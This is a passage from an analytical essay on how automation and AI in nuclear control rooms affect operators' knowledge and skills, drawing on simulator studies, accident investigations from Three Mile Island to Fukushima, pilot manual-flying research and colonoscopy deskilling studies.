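That choice becomes more urgent as crews shrink. *Adaptive Automation* (O'Hara and Higgins, 2020), a review for the NRC, quotes an estimate that staff account for well over half the cost of operating and maintaining a typical nuclear plant. Designers of small modular reactors therefore hope to run them with fewer people, which the NRC has identified as a potential safety issue. If three people do the work of five, each has to cover more of the plant, unless machines or outside experts take on some of the work.

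The NRC and the Halden researchers had already studied smaller crews. *A Study of Control Room Staffing Levels for Advanced Reactors* (Hallbert, Sebok and Morisseau, 2000) describes simulator tests with eight crews from the Loviisa plant in Finland. Four crews worked in a simulator of a conventional plant and four in a simulator of an advanced plant with passive safety systems, which use natural forces, such as gravity and the circulation of warm water, instead of powered pumps. The researchers tested both crews of the size US rules required and smaller crews.

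One of the five scenarios was a total loss of feedwater. Another combined a ruptured steam generator tube with a fire in the turbine hall and a stuck safety valve. During each scenario, the researchers repeatedly measured workload, situation awareness and how well the crew worked together. They also rated the crew's performance and its control of the plant.

Hallbert and colleagues found that crew size and plant type each affected performance, and that the effect of crew size depended on the type of plant. This matters for staffing rules because a crew size that is safe at a reactor with passive cooling may not be safe at a conventional one. By the same reasoning, evidence that operators at one plant can manage with task-limited knowledge would not automatically apply to another.

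The advanced plant had both a different control room and different safety systems, so the study cannot show which of them caused a benefit or a difficulty. Only four crews worked in each plant, so one particularly good or bad crew could have influenced the comparison considerably.

*Human Factors Assessment of a New Control Room System* (Leitner and Miller, 2022) describes how consultants tested the fully digital control room of Finland's Olkiluoto 3 reactor with six licensed crews in 2019, before the reactor started up. Each of four scenarios ran three times, with a different crew each time, and was planned to last three to six hours. The scenarios ranged from normal operation to emergencies and included a failure of the electronic operating manual and problems with the digital controls. A crew normally had three operators and could call in a safety engineer if something serious happened.

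The consultants rated a crew's situation awareness as adequate if at least one member understood the state of the plant and could act on that understanding. This is a reasonable way to judge a team, but a crew could pass with one well-informed operator and two who did not follow what was happening. A plant that planned to give only one person full knowledge could test that arrangement by running the same scenarios and calling that person away halfway through.

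Leitner and Miller also found that understanding is hard to measure. When they stopped the simulator and asked operators about their next task, one might answer that it was to raise power to 5 percent and another that it was to open a certain valve. Both answers were correct, but it was hard to tell whether the two operators understood the situation the same way. The Finnish regulator used the results in deciding whether the plant was ready to operate. The test did not compare degrees of automation or kinds of training, so it does not directly show whether these crews needed to know as much as they did.

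### Displays and automation that hands work back

Some designers hope better automation will reduce how much operators have to remember or practise. One approach is to make the automation transparent, so that the display shows what it is doing, why, and what it will do next. Another is to have the automation hand some of the work back to operators as conditions change.

Turbine controls at Nordic plants illustrate why transparency could help. An automatic sequence starts and shuts down the turbine, typically in 50 to 70 small steps. Researchers interviewed and tested 19 participants from five control rooms. According to a summary of the work by Fernandes and colleagues, operators were uneasy about the system, described surprising behaviour when they switched from manual to automatic control, and found it hard to know what to do if the sequence stopped partway.

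Suppose an automated sequence stops because it has not received the signal that a drain valve is open. A poor display might show only that the sequence has been interrupted, while a transparent one would name the valve and the missing signal, so the operator would not need to memorise the logic of every step. But the operator would still have to decide whether the valve was closed or its sensor had failed, and whether it was safe to continue by hand. Transparency can replace some knowledge of the automation more easily than knowledge of the plant.

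Reviews of experiments in several fields have found that transparent displays can improve situation awareness and help people recover when automation fails. But the Halden researchers who ran the procedure experiment have asked their colleagues to be less enthusiastic about transparency, partly because people use the word so loosely. A display that gives a reason for every action may help during a slow start-up but get in the way during a fast transient. Designers would have to test each display with crews under both conditions.

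Adaptive automation changes how much the machine does while people are working. It might take over a task when an operator is overloaded or performing badly, then return it later. O'Hara and Higgins reviewed published research, consulted experts and visited a nuclear plant designer that was developing such systems. They found that adaptive automation generally improved performance and helped operators understand what it was doing. More limited research suggested that it also helped them recognise and recover from failures.

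O'Hara and Higgins found that adaptive systems worked better when they followed the same etiquette as human crew members. An operator who hands over a task normally says so, waits until the colleague is ready and does not interrupt a more important job. A machine that returned control of the feedwater in the middle of another operator's report could cause the confusion it was supposed to prevent.

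There was little evidence from nuclear plants. The review said researchers still needed operational adaptive systems, and it found few guidelines for designing or evaluating them. Its favourable conclusions are therefore a reason for plant owners to test the idea, but they do not show that it will work in their control rooms.

Adaptive automation could also preserve skill, because operators would still do part of the work, but this depends on when they do it. For example, a controller might give an operator manual control of the feedwater for 20 minutes in every quiet shift and take it back whenever the workload rises. An operator who works 150 shifts a year, 120 of them quiet, would get 40 hours of manual practice, all under easy conditions. However, the controller might fail during a difficult transient. The operator would need simulator sessions to practise difficult transients, and enough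 knowledge of the plant to recognise when conditions were no longer easy.

### Experienced crews and new automation

The crews in these experiments learned their skills before they used the new automation, so their good results may be due more to that experience than to the automation. Bainbridge had the same concern about plants that relied on former manual operators.

Simulator studies also end before operators' skills have had time to fade. At Olkiluoto, for example, each crew took part in two one-day trials. Such studies can test whether operators notice a failure, understand a display or work well in a smaller crew, but not how well they would take over a task they had not done by hand for five years.

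Failures are also much more frequent in a simulator than in a real plant. In the Halden valve experiment, every crew faced a stuck relief valve in all four scenarios, so after the first one they had good reason to watch for another. People usually detect later failures better than the first, so researchers should report results for the first failure separately.

New research facilities could help with some of this. *A Level-of-Automation Testbed for Nuclear Power Plants* (2025) is based on the expectation that economic pressure will lead advanced reactors to use more automation. A testbed lets researchers vary the automation while keeping the plant and scenarios the same, but building one does not in itself provide evidence about crews. Fernandes and colleagues have only proposed their experiments on adaptive procedures, which would measure response times and accuracy and include observations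 and interviews. The AI support in the simulated formaldehyde plant was tested with students, but the results do not show how a licensed reactor crew would use similar advice.

Plants could collect the missing long-term evidence themselves. Licensed operators already return to the simulator for requalification, the recurring training and testing required to keep their licences. Before automating a function, a plant could test each crew on doing it by hand, then repeat the test at intervals for several years with the automation switched off. Some crews would have to go without extra practice between tests, or the results would show only that the practice worked. Testing those crews on a simulator task with no safety role in the real plant would avoid putting the public at risk.

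## Accidents and operating experience at nuclear plants

A real accident comes without warning, often years after the crew last practised for anything like it. Investigators can later compare the plant's records with the operators' recollections to work out what the crew knew, had rehearsed and misread. Official bodies did this for four events between 1979 and 2011. The crews had trained on the whole plant and worked with conventional automation, not AI, so we can't tell from the reports how operators who knew only what their tasks required would have done. But we can ask which knowledge mattered in each event and whether a narrower course would have included it.

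### Three Mile Island, 1979

Early on 28 March 1979, the main feedwater pumps stopped at Three Mile Island unit 2, a pressurized water reactor in Pennsylvania. Pressure in the reactor's cooling circuit rose, a relief valve opened to let off steam, and the reactor shut down automatically. The valve should have closed once the pressure fell, but it stuck open. A lamp on the panel went out, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed, but the lamp showed only the electrical signal to the valve, not its position. Coolant escaped for more than two hours.

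Emergency pumps started automatically to replace the lost water, but the operators were watching the water level in the pressurizer, which was high. They had learned not to let the pressurizer fill completely, or "go solid", because without the usual cushion of steam above the water, the pressure becomes hard to control. Normally, a high level also means that the whole circuit has plenty of water. But with the relief valve at the top of the pressurizer stuck open, water rose into the pressurizer while steam formed elsewhere in the circuit, so the level stayed high as the core lost its cooling water.

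The President's Commission on the accident, known as the Kemeny Commission, found that the operators cut the emergency flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Much of the core was uncovered for long periods and suffered severe damage. If the operators had left the flow alone, the stuck valve would not have led to core damage. The commission judged that the operators' training might have been adequate for normal operation but had not covered serious accidents enough. Even senior operators did not understand the plant deeply enough to deal with such confusing conditions.

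GAO's *Three Mile Island* (1980), a review by the auditors of the US Congress, compared eight investigations of the accident and found that most blamed a combination of equipment faults, poor design, inadequate procedures and inadequate training. Atomic Insights' *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, a post on a nuclear energy blog, argues that the operators had in effect learned from their training and bad procedures to cut the flow when they saw the level rising. This is compatible with the commission's account. The crew had learned a rule that usually worked, but not why it worked, so they could not tell when it no longer applied.

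The accident at Three Mile Island seems to favour full plant knowledge. The pressure was falling while the temperature stayed about the same, and an operator who understood how pressure affects boiling could have inferred that the circuit was losing water. But the crew would also have saved the core without that understanding if they had followed a rule never to reduce emergency cooling unless the pressure was well above the point at which the water would boil. Plants later installed meters that show this margin directly. The weakness of such a rule is that somebody has to foresee the need for it, and before 1979 the people who wrote the procedures had not.

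Operators would be just as tempted to override an AI because one familiar reading looks wrong, but the remedy might be different. The emergency pumps started under a fixed rule, so a plant could safely tell its operators to leave them running unless certain conditions held. An AI controller that used the pressurizer level as an input might have cut the flow itself, and an operator ordered never to interfere would not have stopped it.

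### Davis-Besse, 1985

The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had a reactor from the same manufacturer. Its steam generators could boil dry in as little as five minutes without feedwater. At 1:35 a.m. on 9 June 1985, one of its two main feedwater pumps stopped while the plant was at 90 percent power. The reactor shut down automatically half a minute later. Both main steam valves then closed when they should not have, which cut off the steam that drove the other pump.

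An operator saw the water level falling and knew that the auxiliary feedwater system would soon start by itself. He had learned in training to start a safety system by hand if it was about to start anyway. He reached for a panel behind the main console but pressed the two buttons for low steam pressure instead of the two for low water level. The control system responded as it would to two broken steam pipes and shut off the auxiliary feedwater to both steam generators.

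The timeline in the NRC's *Loss of Main and Auxiliary Feedwater Event at the Davis-Besse Plant* (1985) shows that one channel of the automatic system had begun to start the feedwater four seconds before the operator pressed the wrong buttons. The shift supervisor corrected the mistake within about a minute. By then both auxiliary pumps had run too fast and stopped, and the valves between the pumps and the steam generators would not reopen. At 1:44 the licensed operators had run out of things to try from the control room.

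The crew restored the feedwater by sending people to the equipment.

| Job outside the control room | Who did it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Open the two stuck valves | Two equipment operators, one for each valve | Both valves open in about three and a half minutes |
| Put an electric start-up pump back into service by opening four valves and fitting fuses | The assistant shift supervisor | Ready in about 4 minutes, though other operators had needed 15 to 20 in a walk-through |
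| Restart the two auxiliary pumps | Two equipment operators who had never done it | Neither pump worked until a more experienced colleague came with a valve wrench |

The steam generators had no feedwater for nearly 12 minutes and essentially boiled dry. The reactor's manufacturer calculated that water would have begun to drop below the top of the core after about 37 minutes if nobody had acted. The plant stabilized about half an hour after the first pump failed, without major damage.

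The restart of the auxiliary pumps is the clearest evidence in these events of the value of practice. The two equipment operators had completed the required training, and the plant tested the mechanism every month. But six shifts took turns at the test, so each shift did it only about twice a year, with steam at 235 pounds per square inch. On the night of the accident the pressure was about 900, and the valves were much harder to turn. One operator did not know how much force he could safely use, and the other had not properly reset the mechanism. The NRC estimated that with more familiarity the crew would have had auxiliary feedwater about five minutes sooner.

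The operator who pressed the wrong buttons had never used them before, and his training simulator did not include that system. Poor labels and an awkward layout also contributed to his mistake. A narrower course with more practice on the actual equipment could well have helped all three men.

Learning only to supervise the auxiliary feedwater system would probably not have helped the assistant shift supervisor think of the start-up pump. The plant had taken that pump out of service in January, and it was not part of the safety system that had failed. He knew that it ran on electricity and so did not depend on steam from the generators, which were boiling dry. Its feedwater also ensured that there would be steam to drive the auxiliary pumps.

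The investigators concluded that in events beyond those a plant is designed for, success depends on operators' training and understanding of systems and equipment, and that detailed step-by-step procedures are not a practical substitute. They also judged that better training on how the plant behaves in a transient had helped more than any other improvement made after Three Mile Island. During the event the relief valve stuck open, as one had at Three Mile Island. Twenty-four seconds after it opened, an operator closed the valve behind it as a precaution, without knowing that the relief valve had failed.

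The crew was less decisive about the last line of defence, which was to pump water directly into the reactor circuit and let it out through the relief valve. The emergency procedure called for this as soon as both steam generators were dry, which it defined partly as a level below 8 inches. The gauge ran from 0 to 250 inches, and the computer display that could have shown the trend was out of order, so the operators did not know they had reached that point. The shift supervisor, who told investigators it was "a pretty drastic step", also knew that it would release radioactive water into the containment building and close the plant for days.

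Anyone who designs a handover from an AI to a person, or from an operator to an expert, should expect two problems. A threshold does little good if people cannot read it, and people will hesitate to act on it if doing so is expensive.

The Davis-Besse event also shows a weakness of relying on an on-call expert. The shift technical advisor was asleep in a building half a mile away when the reactor shut down. He drove over and reached the control room about 15 minutes later, when the worst was nearly over. The crew asked him to make the emergency notifications, but his first call to the NRC did not convey how serious the event had been, because he had not seen it. An expert at a remote centre could have joined sooner by video but would still have missed the start.

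Plants need people who can work around several simultaneous failures, whether or not the failed equipment contains AI. But the crew at Davis-Besse knew that something was badly wrong because the water levels were falling and the pumps had visibly stopped. If an AI failed while its outputs still looked normal, an equally skilled crew might respond too late.

### H.B. Robinson, 2010

On the evening of 28 March 2010, an electrical cable failed and caught fire at the H.B. Robinson plant in South Carolina. A circuit breaker that should have isolated the fault did not open, and the reactor shut down automatically. The loss of power left some drain valves open, so steam kept flowing to the condenser and removed heat from the reactor's cooling system. The system cooled faster than the permitted 100 degrees Fahrenheit an hour, and its pressure fell far enough to trigger emergency water injection.

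The crew did not recognise how fast the reactor was cooling. After about 33 minutes an instrument circuit unexpectedly lost power, which happened to close the main steam valves and stop the cooldown. According to the NRC's *H. B. Robinson Steam Electric Plant* (2010), the operators should have stopped it themselves.

Meanwhile, the plant nearly lost cooling for the seals of its main coolant pumps. If those seals overheat, the reactor circuit can leak. One cooling supply had stopped because a valve closed when its power was interrupted, and nobody noticed for 39 minutes. The other drew on a tank that was running empty because a faulty modification had disabled the automatic switch to a larger tank. The crew reopened the valve at 19:31, six minutes before the tank ran dry, so the seals always had some cooling. The agency's analysts put the probability of core damage in such an event at about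 1 in 24,000, high enough to justify a larger inspection team.

Four hours after the first fire, the operators caused a second one by resetting a protective relay, which sent power back into damaged equipment. They were following a procedure for an undamaged plant and had not found out why the relay had tripped. An alarm for the damaged transformer was still showing when they reset it.

These operators had full licences, and they did not need advanced physics to notice what they missed. Their training had misled them. On the simulator, the valve in the seal cooling supply stayed open when its power failed, so they did not expect it to close in the plant. Two crew members told the NRC that they had thought emergency injection was normal after the loss of a coolant pump. They had learned this in a recent exercise that started from 50 percent power. The real event began at full power, where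 injection was less likely, so the injection should have made them look for another cause.

Whether narrower training would have made things worse is less clear. The fault spread from the electrical system to the steam system and then to the reactor, so someone had to work out how the problems were connected, which would have been harder for operators who each knew only one system. But the Robinson crew had trained on all three and still did not make the connection. They might have gained more from practising a few basic checks, such as following temperature and pressure after every shutdown. Four of the six earlier crew evaluations that the inspectors sampled had noted weaknesses in this kind of monitoring or control.

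The number of people at the panels mattered too. A third operator spent roughly the first half hour on the fire procedure, as expected under the plant's rules, which left two people to deal with the reactor. Both later said they had missed having someone to check the panels independently. The shift manager and the shift technical advisor were distracted by working out which emergency level to declare. The technical advisor did notice, however, when an operator lined up the valves wrongly on the first attempt to switch the pumps to the larger tank. At Davis-Besse, the advisor had arrived too late to provide a similar check.

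The inspection team only established facts and left later inspections to identify any violations. Eurasia Review's *Oversight At South Carolina Nuclear Plant Increased By NRC* reports that the regulator later issued a finding of low to moderate safety significance because the owner had failed to design and carry out adequate training on the pump seals. The NRC's *Operating Experience Smart Sample (OpESS) FY 2010-02* then directed inspectors' attention to how other plants trained crews for complicated shutdowns.

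The mismatch between simulator and plant could easily recur with AI. Suppose engineers retrain a controller to save fuel, but the simulator keeps the old version for another six months. Crews would practise with a controller that behaves differently from the one in the plant, and more practice might make them more confident in expecting the wrong response. Task-limited training would be especially vulnerable because it relies heavily on practice with the AI. An operator with wider knowledge would have some chance of noticing that the plant is not behaving as they would expect from the physics.

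### Fukushima Daiichi unit 1, 2011

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut off external power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and its three running reactors shut down automatically. Less than an hour later, a tsunami flooded the plant and knocked out unit 1's emergency diesel generators and batteries. Unit 1 had an isolation condenser, a cooling system that works without a pump, but only when its valves are open. Steam from the reactor condenses in tubes inside a tank of cold water, and the condensed water flows back to the reactor by gravity.

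The condenser had started automatically after the earthquake, and the crew had been switching it on and off to keep the reactor from cooling too quickly. It was off when the tsunami struck. The control circuits were also designed to close its valves if they detected a broken pipe, and the loss of battery power triggered the same response. With the panels dark, the crew could not tell whether the valves were open.

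*Accident response at TEPCO's Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS*, from the Japanese government's Investigation Committee on the Accident at Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations, attributed the crew's difficulty with the condenser to a lack of experience. Nobody on the shift had operated it before that day, though some had heard from older colleagues that it blew steam out of the side of the building with a roar. When a few lamps came back on at about 18:18, the crew saw that valves were closed and opened them. They saw a little steam, which soon stopped. Fearing that the tank had run dry, they closed a valve again a few minutes later. Staff in the site's emergency centre still believed that the condenser was cooling the reactor.

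Later inspection found the tanks more than half full. The parliamentary commission, which reported in 2012, concluded that better knowledge of severe accidents and better training would have made a more effective response possible. It considered this a failure of the company, not of the individuals on shift.

The condenser is important in most accounts of the accident. TEPCO, the plant's owner, listed the condenser's shutdown first among its lessons from the site, and Japan's nuclear regulator, the NRA, analysed the condenser's operating status as a separate issue. The Science Council of Japan (2017) included it among the key issues that might have kept the accident from becoming severe. It is less certain that a better-informed crew could have saved the reactor that evening, because unit 1 had been almost without cooling for more than two and a half hours when the lamps came back. Knowing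 how the condenser worked would have helped most in the first minutes after the power failed, when someone could have worked out that the valves had probably closed and told the emergency centre to find another source of water.

To supervise the condenser at Fukushima, an operator needed to know only that the valves close when the control power fails, how much steam a working condenser gives off, and how long the tank lasts. One session on this system would have covered more of what the crew lacked than another course on reactor physics. Fukushima could therefore support the case for task-limited training, if the task included supervising the condenser. The danger is that a shorter course would leave out systems like this one, because they start by themselves and are almost never needed.

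Of the four events, this one probably has the most in common with a future in which AI runs functions that operators seldom touch. The crew knew the condenser existed but had no experience to help them judge whether it was working. Operators would likewise need to have seen what an AI controller does when it loses power, sensors or communications. However, Fukushima is a poor guide to ordinary AI failures, because few crews will have to manage without lights, gauges or batteries.

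### Digital control rooms and weak fundamentals

Accidents show little about how operators work on ordinary shifts. Vicente, Roth and Mumaw (2001), in *How do operators monitor a complex, dynamic work domain?*, studied how crews keep track of a plant in normal operation and how control room technology affects this. In an earlier phase, they had observed operators at two plants with older control rooms and found that the difficult part of monitoring was usually working out which alarms and odd readings mattered, rather than spotting a faint signal on a quiet panel. Maintenance, tests and worn instruments filled the panels with both.

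Monitoring alarms takes knowledge of the plant and of the day's work, which complicates Bainbridge's picture of people failing to stay alert while nothing happens. An operator who knows that a pump is out for repair can dismiss its alarm, while one who doesn't may waste time on it or, worse, learn to ignore such alarms. An AI that filtered out irrelevant alarms would reduce the need for this knowledge, but operators would have to trust that it had filtered out the right ones.

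*Evolution of Workload Demands of the Control Room with Plant Technology*, by Lin, Matthews and colleagues, describes a related field study from 1998 by the same three researchers. The study included interviews with operators at a modern plant, with more automation and computer displays, and at conventional plants with hard-wired panels. The modern control room required more knowledge of the interface and created additional workload. Operators have to find a reading on a computer, while on a wall panel it is always in the same place.

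The comparison covered only a few plants, which differed in more than their displays, but it gives reason to doubt that automation leaves operators with less to learn. If a crew has to master the AI and its screens as well as the plant, either total training time must rise or other training must be cut. That strengthens the practical case for teaching less about the plant, though the omitted knowledge would be no less useful. Plants may also have little choice about the change because, according to *Defining mutual awareness*, a survey of US reactor operators, ageing analogue equipment and a lack of replacement parts have pushed control rooms towards digital technology.

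Regulators and the industry have also worried about basic skills in plants with conventional automation. They use the term "operator fundamentals" for habits such as watching important readings closely, making changes precisely, acting cautiously and understanding how the plant works. The NRC's *Lapses in Operator Fundamentals*, a set of slides from about 2020, attributes four reactor shutdowns in 18 months to such lapses. In one example, operators meant to raise the pressure in the reactor circuit but changed the wrong value on the controller. In another, they withdrew control rods continuously during a start-up, and the reactor's power rose at a rate of a thousandfold per minute.

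The US had about 95 reactors at the time, so four shutdowns in 18 months is about one for every 36 years of reactor operation. That is rare, and the slides do not show whether lapses were becoming more common or whether the operators had lost a skill or never had it. Infrequent practice is a plausible cause in the start-up cases. If a plant starts up only after refuelling every 18 months, and six crews take turns, each crew performs a start-up once every nine years.

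The industry had already responded to the problem. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations issued guidance on fundamentals in 2011 and 2017. The Utilities Service Alliance, a group of plant operators, then assessed eight of its nine sites in 2018. It wanted every site to have carried out the 2017 recommendations before outside evaluators arrived. This suggests that companies took the recommendations seriously, but it doesn't show whether operators improved.

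Two cases reported by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group often critical of the industry, suggest different weaknesses. Lochbaum (2017), in *Grand Gulf*, recounts that operators at a Mississippi plant let reactor power swing by more than 10 percent while staff looked for a control system fault. The operators had not recognised that swings this large exceeded a long-standing limit and required immediate shutdown. *Nuclear Near-Miss at Pilgrim* reports that operators at Pilgrim in Massachusetts restarted a cooling system during a winter storm but omitted the second step of the procedure, opening a cooling water valve, and that two alarms did not alert them to the omission.

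Even a task-limited course for anyone supervising reactor power should cover the limit that the Grand Gulf operators missed, and the Pilgrim operators had the instruction in front of them. Neither case is therefore good evidence that operators need to know more about the plant. Both suggest that a plant should not rely on its operators to remember or carry out everything they have learned, however much that is.

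### What accident reports leave out

A defender of automation can object that all this evidence comes from a biased sample. Investigators write hundreds of pages when a crew mishandles a failure, but nobody writes a report when a controller keeps a water level steady for thirty years and prevents the mistakes people would have made by hand. Reports will therefore make automation look more dangerous, and operators' skill more important, than they are.

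A hypothetical example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose operators who do a task by hand cause one reportable event a year across a fleet of plants. Automation prevents nine in ten of these events, but once every five years it fails and an out-of-practice crew handles the failure badly.

| Over twenty years | Task done by hand | Task automated |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary human errors | 20 | 2 |
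| Mishandled automation failures | 0 | 4 |
| Total reports | 20 | 6 |

If automation prevented 18 of 20 ordinary events at a group of nuclear plants but added four failures caused by operators' lack of practice, the total would fall by 70 percent, to six. Lack of practice would be the reported cause of two-thirds of those six events. The plants would be less safe only if the added failures did, on average, more than 18 / 4 = 4.5 times as much harm as an ordinary event. Accident reports alone cannot supply the numbers for this calculation because they do not count the events that automation prevented.

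An NRC review of 37 operating events included only those in which human performance played a part and the estimated chance of core damage was at least 1 in 100,000. Such a sample can show how people contribute to serious events, but not how often they do, or how often automation prevents such events. Collecting more reports does not solve this problem if investigators select them in the same way. Another set of 17 NRC studies was more balanced because it looked at factors that helped operators as well as those that hindered them, but those studies also began with an event.

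The same bias can hide the value of operators' knowledge. An operator who understands the whole plant may notice a small mismatch between two systems and correct it before any alarm sounds, perhaps leaving only a line in the log. The record omits both the problems operators catch early and the errors automation prevents, and nobody knows which are more common.

The selection of events for investigation matters less when people with different experience face the same problem in the same event. At Davis-Besse, two operators who had never restarted an auxiliary pump failed, and a more experienced colleague then succeeded with the same pumps under nearly the same conditions. The NRC's decision to investigate did not affect how hard the pumps were to restart. Still, a comparison of three people on one night is very little evidence, and it concerns practice at one task rather than knowledge of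 the whole plant.

Plants could gather better evidence by recording every time automation hands work to a crew, including when the outcome is good. They would need to note how the crew learned of the problem, when its members had last practised the task, and whether they used knowledge from outside that task. Plants could then compare successes with failures instead of inferring the value of training only from their worst incidents.

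## Skill loss measured in pilots and doctors

Such records would show how crews cope when they have to take over from automation, but not how their skills change in the years between those events. The closest evidence on skill changes comes from airline pilots, who have used autopilots for decades, and from doctors who use AI to look for growths in the bowel.

### Pilots who seldom fly by hand

Pilots who rely on automation seem to keep their ability to control the aircraft better than the cognitive skills that manual flying requires, such as keeping track of where the aircraft is. Gan and Gan cite a 2014 simulator study by Casner and colleagues that found this. The result agrees with the laboratory finding that people lose cognitive skills faster than physical ones.

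The same pattern in a control room could mislead a training manager. If operators take over the feedwater from an AI once a year and hold the water level steady, the manager would be reassured about their handling, but the operators might have become much worse at working out why the level had moved. Bainbridge expected both abilities to fade. The pilots' results suggest that a plant should test diagnosis separately and perhaps more often.

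In simulator tests by Ebbatson and colleagues (2010), airline pilots' manual handling was related to how much they had flown recently. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 randomly selected short-haul and long-haul airline pilots fly a precision approach by hand. Recent flight practice predicted their performance more strongly than total flying experience or time since flight school.

A short-haul pilot may land several times a day and a long-haul pilot only a few times a month, so the two groups get very different amounts of practice even if both have flown for twenty years. Because the comparison is not an experiment, differences in skill may have other causes. Long-haul pilots may be older and fly larger aircraft, and within either group, the pilots who fly by hand most often may be those who were already good at it.

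If recent practice matters more than accumulated experience, a plant can't assume that its veterans can take over from an AI just because they once did the job by hand. The finding also gives some support to task-limited training, which leaves more time to practise each task. But pilots can rehearse a precision approach in nearly the same form every time, and the studies do not show that recent practice of one task helps with a fault nobody has rehearsed.

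Regulators have acted on the concern but have not measured the results well. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) encouraged airlines to include manual flying in ordinary operations and training, citing an increase in manual handling errors and reasoning that continuous use of automation does not reinforce manual flying skills. A working group from government and industry made a similar recommendation later that year. In 2016, however, the Department of Transportation's Inspector General found that the FAA had no process for ensuring that pilots kept up their manual flying and could not easily determine how often they flew by hand.

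That makes it hard to tell whether the advice worked. A fair test would compare pilots before and after their airlines increased manual flying, which requires a record of how much manual flying they did. US rules do require an airline pilot to have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days. A pilot could meet that minimum while the autopilot flew nearly all of the time between takeoff and landing, so the rule guarantees little practice at the mental work that Casner and colleagues found more fragile.

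### Colonoscopy before and after AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can become cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. AI software can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres introduced it. The centres had introduced AI in late 2021 as part of a trial, and then used it on some days but not others, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. The comparison left out the first 100 examinations at each centre, while doctors got used to the system.

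The adenoma detection rate without AI fell from 28.4 percent (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4 percent (145 of 648). At the earlier rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years' experience, so inexperience does not explain the fall. The 95 percent confidence interval for the size of the fall is wide, from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

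The link with AI remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. The second period also had more men, which should have raised the detection rate because men have adenomas more often. But the periods differed in other ways. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The study had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so it could not show whether they had begun to hurry. The two centres with the highest initial rates also had the largest falls, as one would expect if those rates had been unusually high by chance.

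The examinations done with AI make the result harder to interpret. Their detection rate was 25.3 percent, also below the 28.4 percent recorded before AI was introduced. An earlier randomised trial found that this software raised detection by about a fifth, so with similar patients and doctors performing as before, the rate should have been roughly 34 percent. The doctors may have become less thorough even with AI, or the software may help less in everyday practice than in trials. It is also possible that the later patients had fewer adenomas, in which case the doctors may not have lost any skill.

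Budzyń and colleagues also concluded from these figures that if exposure to AI weakens doctors' unaided work, trials that compare examinations with and without AI will exaggerate its benefit, because doctors working without AI do worse than they used to. A nuclear plant could make the same mistake if it compared shifts with its AI on and off without having tested its crews before installation.

### Lost skill or less effort

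Even if the fall was real, three months is a short time to lose a skill practised for decades. The researchers argued that experienced doctors' skills were unlikely to change much in that time for unrelated reasons. That helps to rule out some other causes, but it also makes skill decay a less plausible explanation. They suggested that doctors used to AI may become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. A comment published by the Science Media Centre, which collects scientists' reactions to new research, raised a similar worry that human experts were putting less effort into their own decisions.

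Doctors may search less because they expect AI to help, and two experiments that Budzyń and colleagues cite fit this explanation. In one, doctors moved their eyes less during a colonoscopy when they had AI. In the other, doctors reading breast X-rays detected less when they expected AI support. These doctors have not necessarily forgotten how to search. If they haven't, the remedy would be to change what they expect or give them a reason to look, whereas people who have lost a skill need practice.

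Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) criticized the study in a letter with the same title, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, arguing that the doctors might have reallocated their skills. With AI watching for polyps, a doctor can pay more attention to exposing the whole lining of the bowel or deciding what a growth is. This shift is harmless while the AI works but becomes unsafe if nobody preserves the ability to manage without it. Van de Sande and colleagues recommended scheduled practice with the AI off and separate audits of performance with and without it.

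In a reply printed with the letter, the Polish study's researchers called their work hypothesis-generating and said trials were still needed to establish whether the effect was real. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in this study and listed seasonal variation among the other possible explanations for its result.

### Contrary results

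A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. The trial counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, rather than adenomas confirmed in a laboratory.

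| Examinations that found such a polyp | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group was detectably better or worse once the AI was removed than at the start. But the result does not rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3 percent to about 23 percent. The less experienced doctors were also still learning. Their final phase came about 17 months after their first, on average, and the experience they gained in between could have hidden some harm from the AI.

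Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies' results differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. If so, the loss may disappear once people get used to working without AI again. A hospital may be able to wait for that, but a control room needs people to perform well as soon as the AI fails. The Polish doctors were closer to that situation because they alternated between working with and without AI. The Norwegian averages cover all of each doctor's examinations after the AI was removed, typically about 100, so poor performance in the first few would hardly affect them.

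A longer study also found no decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), by Taishi Okumura and colleagues, followed a single Japanese centre for three years, with AI in half of its examination rooms. It covered 53 doctors and 4,712 colonoscopies, according to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). Doctors who had detected adenomas in at least a quarter of patients before the centre introduced AI continued to improve in examinations without it, and the other doctors showed no significant change.

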